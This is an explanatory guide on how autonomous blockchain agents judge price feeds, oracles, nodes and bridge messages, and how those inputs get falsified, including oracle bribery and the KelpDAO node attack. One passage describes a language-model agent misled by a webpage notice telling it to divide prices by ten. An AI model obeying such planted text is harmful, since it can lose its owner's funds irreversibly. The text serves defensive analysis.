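# Which data sources an autonomous agent on a blockchain can trust, and how to detect manipulated observations

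## What an on-chain agent observes and how an observation can be false

An autonomous agent on a blockchain is a program that observes, decides and sends transactions without a person approving each one. These agents trade tokens, lend and borrow, and move funds between accounts. Some follow fixed rules, while newer ones use a language model to decide. Both kinds act on reports of things they cannot inspect directly, such as a price or an event on another network. A false report can lead an agent to give money away in a transaction that nobody can reverse. Simpler programs have already lost money this way. Decentralised finance (DeFi), which provides financial services through programs on blockchains, lost $403.2 million in 2022 to 41 attacks on the data those programs read, according to Chainalysis figures cited in a Bank for International Settlements paper, *The oracle problem and the future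 of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023).

### The ledger, the programs on it and the facts they need

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers each keep a copy of. They add records in batches called blocks, and shared rules determine which records are valid. Ethereum, the network that most research on this subject deals with, also stores programs called smart contracts on its ledger. A contract can hold funds and runs when a transaction calls it. Every computer that checks the block also runs the contract and must get the same result. A transaction either takes full effect or leaves the ledger unchanged. *SoK* (Werner, Perez and colleagues, 2021), a survey of decentralized finance (DeFi), calls this property atomicity.

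An agent reads the blockchain by sending requests, called remote procedure calls (RPCs), to a node, which is a computer that runs the network's software and returns data about the state of the ledger. For example, the agent can request an account's balance. *Nodes and clients*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, recommends running one's own node because such a node verifies every block itself. If the agent uses a third party's node instead, it is trusting that party to report the correct balance until it checks the balance itself.

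Contracts cannot look anything up outside the ledger because, as Collins explains in *Oracles*, if thousands of nodes each queried a website for the price of ETH, Ethereum's currency, they would get different answers at different moments and could no longer agree on the state of the ledger. An oracle solves this problem by writing one answer onto the blockchain, where every node reads the same number. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) describes the stages of this work for a price. The oracle collects raw prices from exchanges and price aggregators, cleans and combines them, submits the result to a contract, and repeats the process to keep the price current. The resulting stream of reports is called a feed, and a wrong number can enter it at any stage.

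Some prices arise on the blockchain itself. An automated market maker is a contract that holds a pool of two tokens and trades with anyone, at a price calculated from the pool's reserves. In the simplest design, the price is the ratio of the two reserves, and a trade must leave their product unchanged. For example, a pool of 1,000 ETH and 2.5 million stablecoins (tokens meant to stay at one dollar each) prices ETH at $2,500. If someone sells 250 ETH into it, the pool holds 1,250 ETH and must hold 2 million stablecoins to keep the product the same. Ignoring fees, the seller receives 500,000 stablecoins, and the price falls to $1,600. Other traders will normally buy the cheap ETH and push the price back up, but until they do, anyone who takes the price from the pool gets $1,600.

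Lending contracts depend on prices more than most. Since they lend to strangers, they require collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral loses too much value, any outsider may repay some or all of the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus, which is a liquidation. Aave, a lending protocol, tracks the danger with a single number, which Aave's *Health Factor* page defines as

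health factor = (value of collateral × liquidation threshold) ÷ value of debt

The protocol sets the threshold as a percentage for each kind of collateral. When the health factor is below 1, outsiders may liquidate up to half of the debt. They may liquidate all of it if the health factor is 0.95 or less, or if it is below 1 and either the collateral or the debt is worth less than $2,000.

### An agent with $1 million

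A hypothetical agent operating under Aave's rules has deposited $1 million of ETH (400 ETH at $2,500 each), with a liquidation threshold of 80 percent, and borrowed 600,000 stablecoins against it. The agent keeps 100,000 stablecoins in reserve and has moved the other 500,000 to a second blockchain, where they earn interest. Its health factor is $800,000 ÷ $600,000, or 1.33, and would fall to 1 if the price of ETH dropped to $1,875.

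To manage this position, the agent reads four kinds of data. It needs token prices to compute the health factor, and its own balances on both blockchains. It also needs messages from the bridge, the service that moves tokens between the two. A bridge typically locks tokens on one blockchain and releases or issues tokens on the other when a message reports the deposit. Finally, the agent reads the news, since word of a flaw in the lending contract may be a reason to exit before any price has moved. A contract takes far fewer kinds of input. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists a contract's inputs as transactions and blockchain state, and a financial agent's as prompts, data interfaces, tools, market data, memories and its counterparties' claims.

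*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, divides an agent's work into observation, planning, authorisation, execution and verification. Suppose its owner has told the agent to repay debt whenever the health factor drops below 1.2. The agent reads a price of $2,200. At that price the collateral is worth $880,000 and the health factor is 1.17, so the agent decides to repay 72,000 stablecoins from its reserve, which would bring the factor back to 1.33. It writes the transaction, signs it with its private key (the secret number that controls the account), sends it to a node and then checks what happened.

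According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, the node then checks that the signature is valid and that the account can pay, adds the transaction to a list of pending ones and passes it to other nodes. Every 12 seconds the network picks one validator, a participant who has put down a deposit in ETH, to propose a block. Other validators re-run the transactions in it and vote. None of these checks covers the agent's reason for repaying, so the transaction is just as valid if the $2,200 was false.

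According to *All You Need to Know About One-Round Finality*, a note on Ethereum's research pages, a block is final after about 16 minutes, and an attacker would then have to sacrifice at least a third of all staked ETH to reverse it. The sender cannot withdraw a transaction once it is in a block, even before the block is final. Algithami contrasts this with querying a weather service, where a wrong answer does little harm and the user can ask again. The news site ForkLog reported that in February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, an AI bot with a crypto wallet, tried to give a stranger four dollars and instead sent its entire token holding, worth about a quarter of a million dollars.

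False data on the ledger can be as hard to undo as a mistaken payment. Duley and colleagues imagine a contract that makes daily payments for a year based on a city's temperature on one date. If someone discovers on the second day that the recorded temperature was wrong, the contract keeps paying based on the wrong figure.

If a false price of $1,600 reaches the lending contract while ETH trades at $2,500 everywhere else, the contract computes a health factor of 0.85 for the example agent, and a liquidator may repay the whole $600,000 debt. With a 5 percent bonus, the liquidator takes $630,000 of collateral at the false price, or 393.75 ETH, which is worth $984,375 at the true price. After the repaid debt is subtracted, the agent has lost $384,375 without making a mistake. It therefore has to watch both the price at which ETH really trades and the price the lending contract will use.

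### Four ways to be wrong

Someone may forge a report or alter a real one in transit. For example, an attacker forges a bridge message reporting that 200,000 stablecoins have returned from the second blockchain, and the agent counts them as reserve and lets its health factor fall. The reporter can also alter the data itself. In a case described by Duley and colleagues, a party to a bet on the temperature bribes the oracle to report less than 10°C on a warmer day. The oracle's signature on that report would be genuine, so the fraud can be detected only if there is also a signature, or some other proof, from the weather station that supplied the reading.

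An oracle can relay its inputs accurately and still report something false, because the inputs themselves may be false. If an exchange's data service freezes at $2,500 while ETH falls to $1,900, the oracle passes on the old price, and the agent computes a health factor of 1.33 when the real one is 1.01. Duley and colleagues describe a similar case in which someone tampers with the thermometer and no one downstream lies or alters anything.

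A report can also be accurate while the market it describes is distorted. Suppose the agent takes its price from the pool above, just after someone has sold 250 ETH into it. The price there really is $1,600. The agent computes a health factor of 0.85 and rushes to raise cash by selling 100 ETH into the same pool. It receives about $148,000, when the ETH would fetch $250,000 anywhere else. Werner and colleagues distinguish this from oracle manipulation, using the example of the stablecoin DAI, which traded at $1.30 on one exchange for about 20 minutes in 2020 and triggered about $89 million of liquidations on the lending service Compound.

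In the fourth kind of fault, the data is correct, but the agent misreads it or is misled by the text around it. Contracts store amounts as whole numbers of tiny units, whose size varies by token. If a stablecoin has six decimal places, a reserve of 100,000 tokens is stored as 100,000,000,000. An agent that assumes eighteen places, as is usual for ETH, reads this as almost nothing and sells collateral to rebuild the reserve. An agent that uses a language model might also open a page that gives the correct price of ETH under a notice that all figures must be divided by ten because of a coming redenomination, and the model does the division. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, lists vulnerability to manipulated context among the risks that grow with an agent's autonomy. Smart contracts and bridges suffered most of the recorded losses from bad data, while what researchers know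 about misled language models comes mainly from experiments.

### Authentic, accurate and representative

Three terms help distinguish these faults. A report is authentic if the party named as its source issued it and nobody has altered it since. It is accurate if it matches the thing it describes. It is representative if the thing it describes can stand in for what the agent needs to know, which in the example is roughly the price at which the agent could sell its ETH.

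| What goes wrong | Authentic? | Accurate? | Representative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone forges or alters the report | No | Usually not | Usually not |
| An honest reporter has false inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Someone has moved the market | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent misreads a sound report | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Caldarelli (2025) notes in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that cryptographic proof can establish that nobody changed a piece of data in delivery, but not that the data was true. People often confuse the two. Caldarelli's example is a university certificate. MIT's digital signature on a record shows that MIT issued it, but readers believe what the record contains because they judge MIT to be trustworthy, and a signature cannot make that judgement for them.

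So a check on signatures deals with the first row of the table and leaves the other three alone. Comparing several sources can expose a frozen exchange, provided that the others do not draw on the same exchange. It does much less against a moved market, and here there is a mathematical result. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, study landowners who earn money for carbon stored in soil. Drying the ground before the measurement makes most sensor models read too much carbon, though every sensor works properly and every reporter is honest. In their model each reading is

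reading = true value + (sensitivity of that sensor × amount of manipulation) + noise

If soil contains 20 grams of carbon per kilogram and drying adds 3 to the readings of three noise-free sensors, they all read 23, as they would at an honest site with 23 grams. Taking the median doesn't help, because it relies on most of the readings being accurate. But if the sensors have known sensitivities to drying of 1, 2 and 4, a manipulation of size 1.5 makes them read 21.5, 23 and 26, and only a true value of 20 fits that pattern. Song and colleagues prove that, for reports with normally distributed errors, this kind of manipulation is identifiable from the reports if and only if the sensors respond to it by different amounts. In their test on 37,280 European soil samples, with a modelled change in moisture, methods that ignored the problem credited up to 57 percent too much carbon.

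Three price feeds that all read the same pool have the same weakness as the identical sensors. To guard against a moved market, an agent needs something that responds differently: a price from another market, an average over a longer time, or a measure of how much anyone could actually trade at the quoted price. An average over time doesn't protect against forged reports that keep arriving, because it includes them. None of these checks help with the case in the last row of the table, where every figure that reached the agent was correct.

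## Choosing sources by what it would cost to falsify them

An attacker who wants the example agent's money will usually falsify whichever input is cheapest to corrupt. The agent's owner can look for that input first by listing everything the agent reads, estimating the cost of corrupting each item, and comparing that cost with what an attacker could earn.

### Tracing what each source depends on

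The example agent's list of inputs begins with the prices, balances, bridge messages and news described earlier. It should also include the agent's memory, which is the notes it saved in earlier sessions and reads back later. Suppose the agent has also bought a hedge on a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay one dollar each if a stated event happens. The hedge is 200,000 shares that pay out if someone hacks the bridge this year, so the official answer on whether a hack happened is another input.

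For each item, the owner lists who operates the source, which vendors supply its data, who holds the keys that can change it, what servers and software it runs on, and which market the number comes from. The owner then does the same for each dependency on that list, stopping at anything the agent can verify itself. The lending contract's price, for example, comes from an oracle contract, which gets it from reporters, who get it from price aggregators, which get it from exchanges. Someone may hold a key that can replace the oracle contract, and several reporters may rent servers from the same cloud company. Comparing this price with one from a website that draws on the same exchanges adds little independent evidence.

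Counting operators by name can mislead too. Caldarelli describes Orisi, an early Bitcoin oracle that relied on several reporters. Because the reporters were anonymous, one person could pose as many of them (a Sybil attack).

The hedge also depends on the prediction market's data, keys and suppliers, and Polymarket, a large prediction market, has had trouble with all three. It settled bets on the war in Ukraine using an outside organisation's map of the front line. In November 2025 someone edited the map without authorisation to show a Russian advance on the town of Myrnohrad, and the advance vanished from the map after a bet resolved (404 Media, *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*). In 2026 the company investigated the suspected theft of a private key to an internal wallet (The Block, *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal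 top-up wallet on Polygon*). In June that year attackers put malicious code on its website through an outside provider, and customers lost about $3 million (ThaiCERT, *Polymarket to Fully Reimburse Users After Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). Trading stopped for about an hour in October after another third-party incident (Huamani, *Polymarket halts trading following third-party security incident*, 2026). Only the map edit falsified evidence for an outcome, but an agent that read outcomes from the website would also have been trusting the outside provider's code.

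The table compares the main kinds of source. An issuer-declared rate is the value that a token's issuer publishes for it, such as the amount of ETH a staking service will pay for each of its tokens.

| Source | What it depends on | A cheap way to falsify it | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain state | Validators, and the node that answers | Take over a rented node | Running one's own node |
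| Pool prices | The pool's reserves and its traders | Make one large trade | Large reserves |
| Oracle networks | Reporters, exchanges, administrators' keys | Steal a key or bribe most reporters | Deposits that dishonest reporters forfeit |
| Issuer-declared rates | The issuer and its keys | Steal the issuer's key | A second party that checks the issuer's reserves |
| Voted outcomes | Token holders and the wording of the question | Buy or bribe votes | Valuable tokens that false voters would lose |
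| News and social posts | The author's account and the site | Hijack one account | Very little |
| The agent's own memory | Everything it has read and saved | Get it to save one false statement | Limits on what it may save |

### Comparing the cost with the prize

*STAKESURE* (2024), a paper on the security of proof-of-stake blockchains, sets out a comparison that researchers use for whole networks. The least an attack could cost must exceed the most that anyone could gain from it. For a data source, this becomes

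cost of falsifying the source > attacker's gains from all its users + gains from side bets

The cost of falsifying a source includes bribes and forfeited deposits. Side bets include betting that a token will fall once news of the attack gets out.

In the previous section, someone's sale of 250 ETH in a pool led the example agent to sell 100 ETH for about $102,000 less than it was worth. Suppose no other agent relies on that pool. An attacker who makes the first sale and buys the ETH back afterwards gains about $102,000, provided that no other trader buys first, and pays less than $4,000 in fees if the pool charges 0.3 percent per trade. An agent with a $10,000 position, a hundredth of the size, would sell 1 ETH and lose about $900, which is less than the attacker's fees. The pool is therefore a safe source for the small agent but not for the large one. It also stops being safe for the small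 agent if a hundred others like it read the same pool and follow the same rule, because together they would sell the same 100 ETH.

This problem is worse for the price that a lending contract uses, since every borrower there depends on it. Suppose that 21 reporters supply the price, the contract takes their median, and each reporter has deposited $200,000, which it forfeits if it lies. An attacker must bribe 11 of them, which costs $2.2 million if each asks only for the value of its deposit. At the false price of $1,600, a liquidator would gain $384,375 from the example agent, less than a fifth of the cost of the bribes. But six borrowers with the same position would bring the gain to $2.3 million, making the attack profitable. The owner should therefore add up all the loans that depend on the feed, which are on the public ledger, and not just the agent's own.

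The same deposit is also easy to count twice. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) studies voters who back several questions with the same money. Suppose voters have staked, or locked up as a deposit, $10 million in total, and 65 percent of it decides any question. An attacker must then risk $6.5 million. That protects a question worth $5 million to the attacker, but if there are two such questions at once, the attacker can use the same votes on both and take $10 million.

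A source that fails the test can still be useful if the agent cannot move money based on that source alone. A post about a hacked bridge costs almost nothing to fake, but it can prompt the agent to check the bridge's balance on the ledger.

### How an optimistic oracle settles a question

A price feed can't be used to determine whether someone has hacked a bridge, because somebody has to read the evidence and interpret the rules. For many such questions, Polymarket uses UMA, an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone objects within a set time.

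When a market opens, Polymarket's contract sends UMA the question and the rules for settling it. Once the answer seems clear, a proposer submits it with a bond, typically $750. Others have between two hours and two days to object, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). If nobody objects, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back.

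Anyone who objects to a proposed answer must post a bond equal to the proposer's. Nechepurenko (2026) explains in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* that the first objection on Polymarket leads to a new request and a new proposal. If someone disputes that proposal too, people who have staked UMA's token vote on the answer. They submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so they can't copy each other. The vote takes two to four days. Voters can choose yes, no, an even split or "too early", and an answer needs 65 percent to pass. Those who voted for a losing answer forfeit part of their stake.

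Few questions get that far. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, about 1 percent. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 past votes and found that 54 percent ended in "too early", which suggests that most disputes concern premature proposals rather than fraud. The other 99 percent of proposals are protected by the chance that somebody is watching. A false answer to an obscure question costs its proposer nothing if nobody notices in time. The example agent should therefore watch for proposals on its own hedge and keep enough money ready to dispute a false one.

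### Why voters might be honest, and how to bribe them

The voters cannot prove to the contract what happened in the world, so the system relies on each of them expecting the others to vote for the true answer, because it is the obvious one to agree on. Game theorists call such an answer a Schelling point. If the question is whether a bridge was hacked, and it wasn't, a voter who expects everyone else to vote "no" expects to lose money by voting "yes". Voters also have a longer-term incentive. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News during a later dispute that token holders want to follow the rules because a manipulated system would make the token worthless.

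There is a well-known argument against relying on the first incentive. Suppose a voter earns $100 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises to pay $101 to anyone who votes falsely, but only if the false answer loses.

| The voter's choice | Majority votes truthfully | Majority votes falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Vote truthfully | $100 | $0 |
| Vote falsely without a bribe | $0 | $100 |
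| Vote falsely with the bribe | $101 | $100 |

The bribe makes voting falsely pay better, whatever the other voters do. If everyone votes falsely as a result, the false answer wins and the briber pays nothing. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described this in 2015 as the P + epsilon attack. The briber needs enough money to make the promise credible, and can lock it in a contract that pays out according to the revealed votes. Sealed voting doesn't prevent the attack, because the votes are eventually made public.

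The table leaves out the harm to the token's price, which is Lambur's point, but a briber can compensate holders for that too. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) calculates what an attacker would have to pay miners, who produce the blocks on networks such as Bitcoin, to attack their own network. The attacker only has to cover each miner's share of the income that the attack destroys. The same reasoning applies to token holders. If all staked tokens are worth $100 million and an attack would lower their price by 10 percent, holders of 65 percent would lose a combined $6.5 million, while buying their tokens would cost $65 million.

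An attacker may also need to persuade only a few people. A 2025 survey of decentralised prediction markets, also titled *SoK*, reports that five wallets controlled 45.6 percent of UMA's votes and that 13 held more than 65 percent. It adds that other voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if they see large holders backing a wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues turn the cost-against-gain test into a rule for votes:

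required stake = possible gain ÷ share of votes that decides the outcome

Open interest, the total value of the positions that a market has yet to settle, gives an estimate of the possible gain from an attack. Suppose that the market on the bridge has $4 million of open interest, only $200,000 of which belongs to the example agent. At a threshold of 65 percent, the market needs about $6.2 million of stake behind it. If voters have staked tokens worth $20 million, it meets that requirement. If the token then loses three-quarters of its value, the stake is worth $5 million and the market no longer meets the requirement, although nothing has happened to the bridge or the agent. *SoK* warns of a spiral in which each successful attack lowers the token's price and makes the next one cheaper.

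When Liu and colleagues applied the rule to challenged Polymarket markets from before June 2026, 24 of about 3,000 failed because the possible gain was larger than the stake needed to control the vote. Even this result makes UMA look safer than it is, because the rule assumes that attackers lose their stake. UMA treats the winning answer as correct, so a majority that votes falsely keeps its tokens.

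### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump. Under the rules on Struct's *Ukraine agrees to give Trump rare earth metals before April*, the answer would be "yes" if Ukraine and the United States agreed by 31 March to any deal explicitly involving Ukrainian rare earths. An announcement of a deal was enough, and the evidence was to be official information from the two governments.

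There was no such agreement, but the market's implied probability of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 percent between 24 and 25 March (Malwa, 2025, *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*). Someone had proposed "yes" before the deadline, others had disputed the proposal, and UMA's voters had approved it.

Suspicion fell on BornTooLate.eth, an account that had accumulated about 1.3 million UMA tokens over more than a year and was one of the five largest stakers. The tokens would have cost more than $2 million, according to Cryptonewz's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025), a copy of a CoinDesk report. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket*, a reposted article, gives a higher figure of 5 million tokens across three accounts, or 25 percent of the votes. Even that would not have met a 65 percent threshold, so holders of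 at least another 40 percent must have voted "yes" too, whether they believed it, were colluding or expected it to win.

Polymarket agreed with its users that the result was wrong. A spokesperson wrote on Discord that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification." But the company said that this was not a "market failure", refused refunds and stood by the voting process. It promised to work with UMA to stop it happening again. Cryptonewz reports that UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack and said the oracle had worked as intended. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* also cites a user of X who blamed negligence by both organisations, saying that Polymarket had published its clarification only after voters had committed their votes. That is one person's account, but it would explain why some honest voters gave the wrong answer.

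Press reports put the amount traded at $7 million and Struct's page shows $9 million, but both figures overstate how much could be won because they count a share each time it changes hands. The market's biggest winner made about $55,000 and its biggest loser lost about $73,000. Spending $2 million on tokens to win $55,000 would make no sense if the tokens became worthless afterwards, but they did not have to. A holder who bought the tokens for other reasons and still has them after the vote has spent almost nothing on the attack, so even a small profit would make it worthwhile. The public figures don't show whether BornTooLate.eth's owner had a bet on the market.

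### The rules since March 2025

UMA's voting application began showing Polymarket's clarifications to voters in May 2025, according to UMA's documentation. This helps voters settle on the same answer, but it also gives Polymarket more influence over that answer. UMA's *What are prediction market clarifications* gives the example of a market on whether the United States would ban TikTok in 2025, where Polymarket wrote in its clarification that the market should resolve to "yes".

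*UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a larger change, a new version of the oracle that Polymarket would manage. UMA approved it on 6 August 2025. Polymarket can now allow only addresses on an approved list to propose answers in a market, while anyone can still dispute them. To join the list, an address must have made at least five proposals in the past six months with more than 95 percent accuracy, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent in the first month of enforcement.

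Those figures show fewer careless proposals, which was the purpose of the list, but they provide little evidence about manipulated votes. One critic, whose objections Polymarket Guide summarises, argued that the problem was how UMA verifies proposals, not the proposals themselves.

OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) describes a new contract that UMA had written by July 2026 to connect its oracle to the second version of Polymarket's oracle. UMA's own automated software opens each request, and only an approved resolver can make the result final. If a request gets stuck, an administrator or arbitrator at Polymarket can settle the market directly. The audit assumes that everyone in these roles is honest and competent, so an agent's owner should add these role holders' keys to the dependency list, next to the token holders.

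Disputed questions still go to a vote of UMA's token holders. In November 2026 Liu and colleagues wrote that there is no independent check on the result if someone manipulates that vote. They propose a reviewer who could examine contested results afterwards and confiscate the stakes of anyone who voted falsely. In their simulations, paying enough voters to check the evidence cost at most about $120 in 99 percent of the markets, assuming a check costs each voter a dollar on average.

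Meanwhile, the sums at stake have grown. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that a $345 million market on peace with Iran was in dispute in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not have met the market's requirement of "permanent" peace. The following month, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding outcomes is open to manipulation.

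The Iran market also has a problem that larger stakes would not solve. If a market's rules allow two readings, nobody can say which voters were wrong, so there is no false vote to punish. Liu and colleagues exclude such markets from their analysis. The example agent should avoid them too, or at least buy its hedge only where the rules define a "hack" and specify what evidence will decide whether one occurred.

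### Where the estimates break down

The cost of an attack and the profit from it are both estimates. Published figures for the tokens behind the March 2025 vote differ almost fourfold, even though the votes are on a public ledger. Side bets are even harder to see, because an attacker can place them on another exchange under another name. An owner who calculates that an attack would cost only slightly more than it could earn should treat the source as unsafe.

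The calculation also assumes that the attacker will pay the full price. In the earlier example, bribing 11 reporters cost $2.2 million, but if a single key can replace the oracle contract, a convincing email to the person who holds it may be enough to steal it. The cost of falsifying a source is therefore the cost of the cheapest route anywhere on its dependency list, and a large deposit does not protect against routes other than bribery.

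Some attackers don't need to make a profit. A competitor may want to ruin a lending service, a government may want to embarrass a prediction market, and a trader may hold a grudge. Raising the cost of an attack will deter some of them, but the owner can't use the potential profit to estimate how much they are willing to spend. Limiting how much money the agent can move based on any one source helps more against these attackers.

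## Reading the state of a blockchain through nodes

A node's ordinary reply contains no proof that it matches the ledger, so falsifying the balance that the example agent sees can be much easier than rewriting the balance on Ethereum itself, which is close to impossible.

A node can report false data, such as 300,000 stablecoins in a reserve that holds 100,000. It can also omit data. The agent sometimes has only two hours to dispute a proposed answer on its prediction-market hedge, and it loses that chance if a node leaves the proposal out of its reply. A node can also lag behind the chain, even without an attacker. Suppose the agent repays 72,000 stablecoins of its debt and then checks its balance owed through a node that is ten minutes behind. The node still shows 600,000, so the agent repays again with the 28,000 it has left.

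A node's correct answer about the newest block can later become wrong, because the network may replace a block before it is final. On Ethereum, the agent should wait for finality, which takes about 16 minutes, before it counts money arriving over the bridge. To check its health factor, it needs the newest block, because liquidators act on that block.

### Asking other people's nodes

The simplest arrangement is to rent access to a node from one provider, which costs little or nothing for light use. The encrypted connection proves that a reply came from that provider, but not that the reply is true, complete or current.

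The agent can send the same query to several providers and act only when enough of the answers match. Each query must name a particular block, or honest nodes that are one block apart will seem to disagree. The agent has to pay for several subscriptions and wait briefly for the slower replies. Matching answers are good evidence only if the providers don't share servers or resell the same service.

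*Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026), a study of 72 bridge hacks, rates how a bridge's signers get blockchain data from node providers on a scale from 1 to 5. A bridge that relies on a single or undocumented provider scores 1. One that silently switches to a backup when its provider fails scores 2, and one that checks whether several providers are running, without comparing their answers, scores 3. To score 5, a bridge must use at least three providers, compare the contents of their answers, and stop when too few agree. The cut-offs are the researchers' own judgement. Seven of the 72 hacks involved feeding a bridge's signers a forged event. Those seven cost $318 million in total, including $292 million stolen from KelpDAO in April 2026.

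A program can reach a wrong conclusion even when every node is honest if it checks the wrong data. Ahmadvand and colleagues mention a 2021 hack of THORChain, whose relayer identified a token by its symbol. Anyone can create a token with any symbol, so the agent should identify its stablecoin by the address of the contract that issues it.

### Running a node

If the agent's owner runs a full node, which verifies every block itself, no provider can give the agent a made-up balance. The owner needs time to install updates and a computer with a few terabytes of fast storage and a permanent internet connection. The example agent has money on two blockchains and would need a node for each.

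The node still receives new blocks from other nodes. An attacker who controls all of its connections can't make it accept an invalid transaction, but can withhold recent blocks so that it falls behind. This is called an eclipse attack, and the owner can look for it by comparing the node's latest block number with one from another source. The node's software may also have a bug. The most serious risk is that someone breaks into the computer running the node, because they can then change the node's answers after it finishes its checks.

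### Checking proofs with a light client

A light client is a small program that checks a node's answers without storing the whole blockchain. It downloads only block headers, which are short summaries of blocks, and asks the node to prove that each answer is consistent with one of them.

The proofs rely on hashes. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same one. Suppose a ledger holds four accounts, A, B, C and D. The network hashes each account's record, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

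root = hash(hash(hash(A), hash(B)), hash(hash(C), hash(D)))

The header contains the root. To prove B's balance, a node sends B's record, the hash of A and the combined hash of C and D. The light client hashes B's record, combines the result with the other hashes to compute the root, and compares this with the root in the header. If the node has changed B's balance, the two roots won't match. This is called a Merkle proof, and it stays short as the ledger grows. With a million accounts paired in this way, a proof would need only 20 hashes. Ethereum's tree has a different shape, but its proofs are also only a few kilobytes.

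The light client also has to check that the header is real. About every 27 hours, Ethereum picks 512 validators at random to sign new headers, and a light client normally accepts a header that at least two-thirds of them have signed. This is a weaker guarantee than finality because Ethereum set no penalty for signing a false header when it introduced these committees in 2021. The light client also needs one recent block from a source it trusts to start.

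A light client checks less than a full node does because it relies on the committee to have rejected invalid transactions. But it runs its checks inside the agent's own program, so an attacker who alters the node cannot use it to deceive the agent. The agent's owner can get both sets of checks by connecting the light client to their own full node. A node can still refuse to answer, but the agent will notice.

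Proofs work less well for event logs, the notices that contracts publish about events such as a deposit or a proposed answer. A node can prove that a particular log is in a particular block, but there is no equally short proof that a log is missing from a range of blocks. Each Ethereum header includes a filter that can rule some blocks out, but it often can't rule out a busy block, and the agent must then download the records of every transaction in that block. A search covering two hours on Ethereum spans 600 blocks. If the contract also records the event in its stored data, reading that data is usually better, because a Merkle proof can show that an entry is empty. For the hedge, the agent would request the contract's record of the question rather than search the logs.

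Newer chains can be harder to check. Many are rollups, where one operator orders the transactions and regularly posts a summary of the results to Ethereum. Often no committee signs the headers, so a light client must either trust the operator about the latest blocks or wait for the summary on Ethereum. On optimistic rollups, a common type, others can challenge that summary for about a week. If the example agent's second blockchain is an optimistic rollup, the owner can check the 500,000 stablecoins there sooner by running a full node, which recomputes the balances from the transaction data.

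### The theft from KelpDAO

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by staked ETH. Its bridge held rsETH in a contract on Ethereum while copies circulated on other blockchains, including a rollup called Unichain. The contract held $1.07 billion, according to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026). The bridge used LayerZero, a messaging system that lets each application choose its own verifiers. A verifier reads the sending blockchain through nodes and signs the messages it finds, and the contract on the receiving blockchain acts on the signed messages. KelpDAO's bridge required only one verifier, which LayerZero Labs ran.

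The verifier read Unichain through a mix of LayerZero's own nodes and outside providers. In an incident report of 18 May, LayerZero (2026) describes how an attacker exploited the verifier's reliance on these nodes. On 6 March, someone tricked a developer who maintained the nodes into downloading malicious code, and used it to steal the keys to the developer's login sessions. From 30 March the attacker explored LayerZero's cloud systems, and between 16 and 18 April altered two running nodes in separate regions. The security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant attribute the attack to North Korea.

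At 16:30 UTC on 18 April the attacker began flooding the outside providers with traffic to knock them offline. The verifier automatically switched to the only nodes still working, which were the two that the attacker had altered. Those nodes reported a message from Unichain that nobody had sent. The verifier signed it, and at 17:35 KelpDAO's contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

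Hypernative (2026), a blockchain security firm, found that other node providers showed no such message, and that only about 49 rsETH existed on Unichain at the time. It also found that two of the verifier's three signers had signed, enough under the verifier's rules. The second signature added no real evidence, because the whole signing service was reading from the altered nodes.

Most of the other protections worked as designed. Nobody stole the signing keys, and the contract checked the signatures correctly. The verifier also waits until the source blockchain has confirmed a message, but the altered nodes returned false confirmations.

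LayerZero's monitoring tools didn't detect the altered nodes, because those nodes gave them correct answers. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, explains that the nodes sent the false message only to the verifier and sent correct answers to every other internet address. A test request from another machine would therefore have found nothing wrong, however often it ran. To catch this kind of attack, an owner has to save the answers that the agent itself received and compare them with answers from an independent source.

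The damage reached people who had never used the bridge. OpenZeppelin reports that the attacker deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens in Aave as collateral and borrowed $190 million of ETH against them. Borrowers soon took all the ETH in several of Aave's lending pools. The example agent keeps its 400 ETH in Aave. If they had been in one of those pools, the agent could not have withdrawn them until somebody repaid or deposited ETH, even if everything it had read was true.

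### A quorum that shrinks

Switching to the surviving nodes is meant to keep a service running through ordinary faults. But it also lets an attacker outvote honest nodes by knocking them offline, which is often much easier than breaking into them.

Suppose the example agent uses four nodes and asks them whether 200,000 stablecoins have arrived over the bridge. The coins haven't arrived, but an attacker has corrupted two of the nodes. The table compares two rules. Under the first, the agent accepts the answer given by most of the nodes that respond. Under the second, it needs three matching answers, however many nodes are working.

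| False answers | True answers | Offline | Majority of those that answer | Three matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
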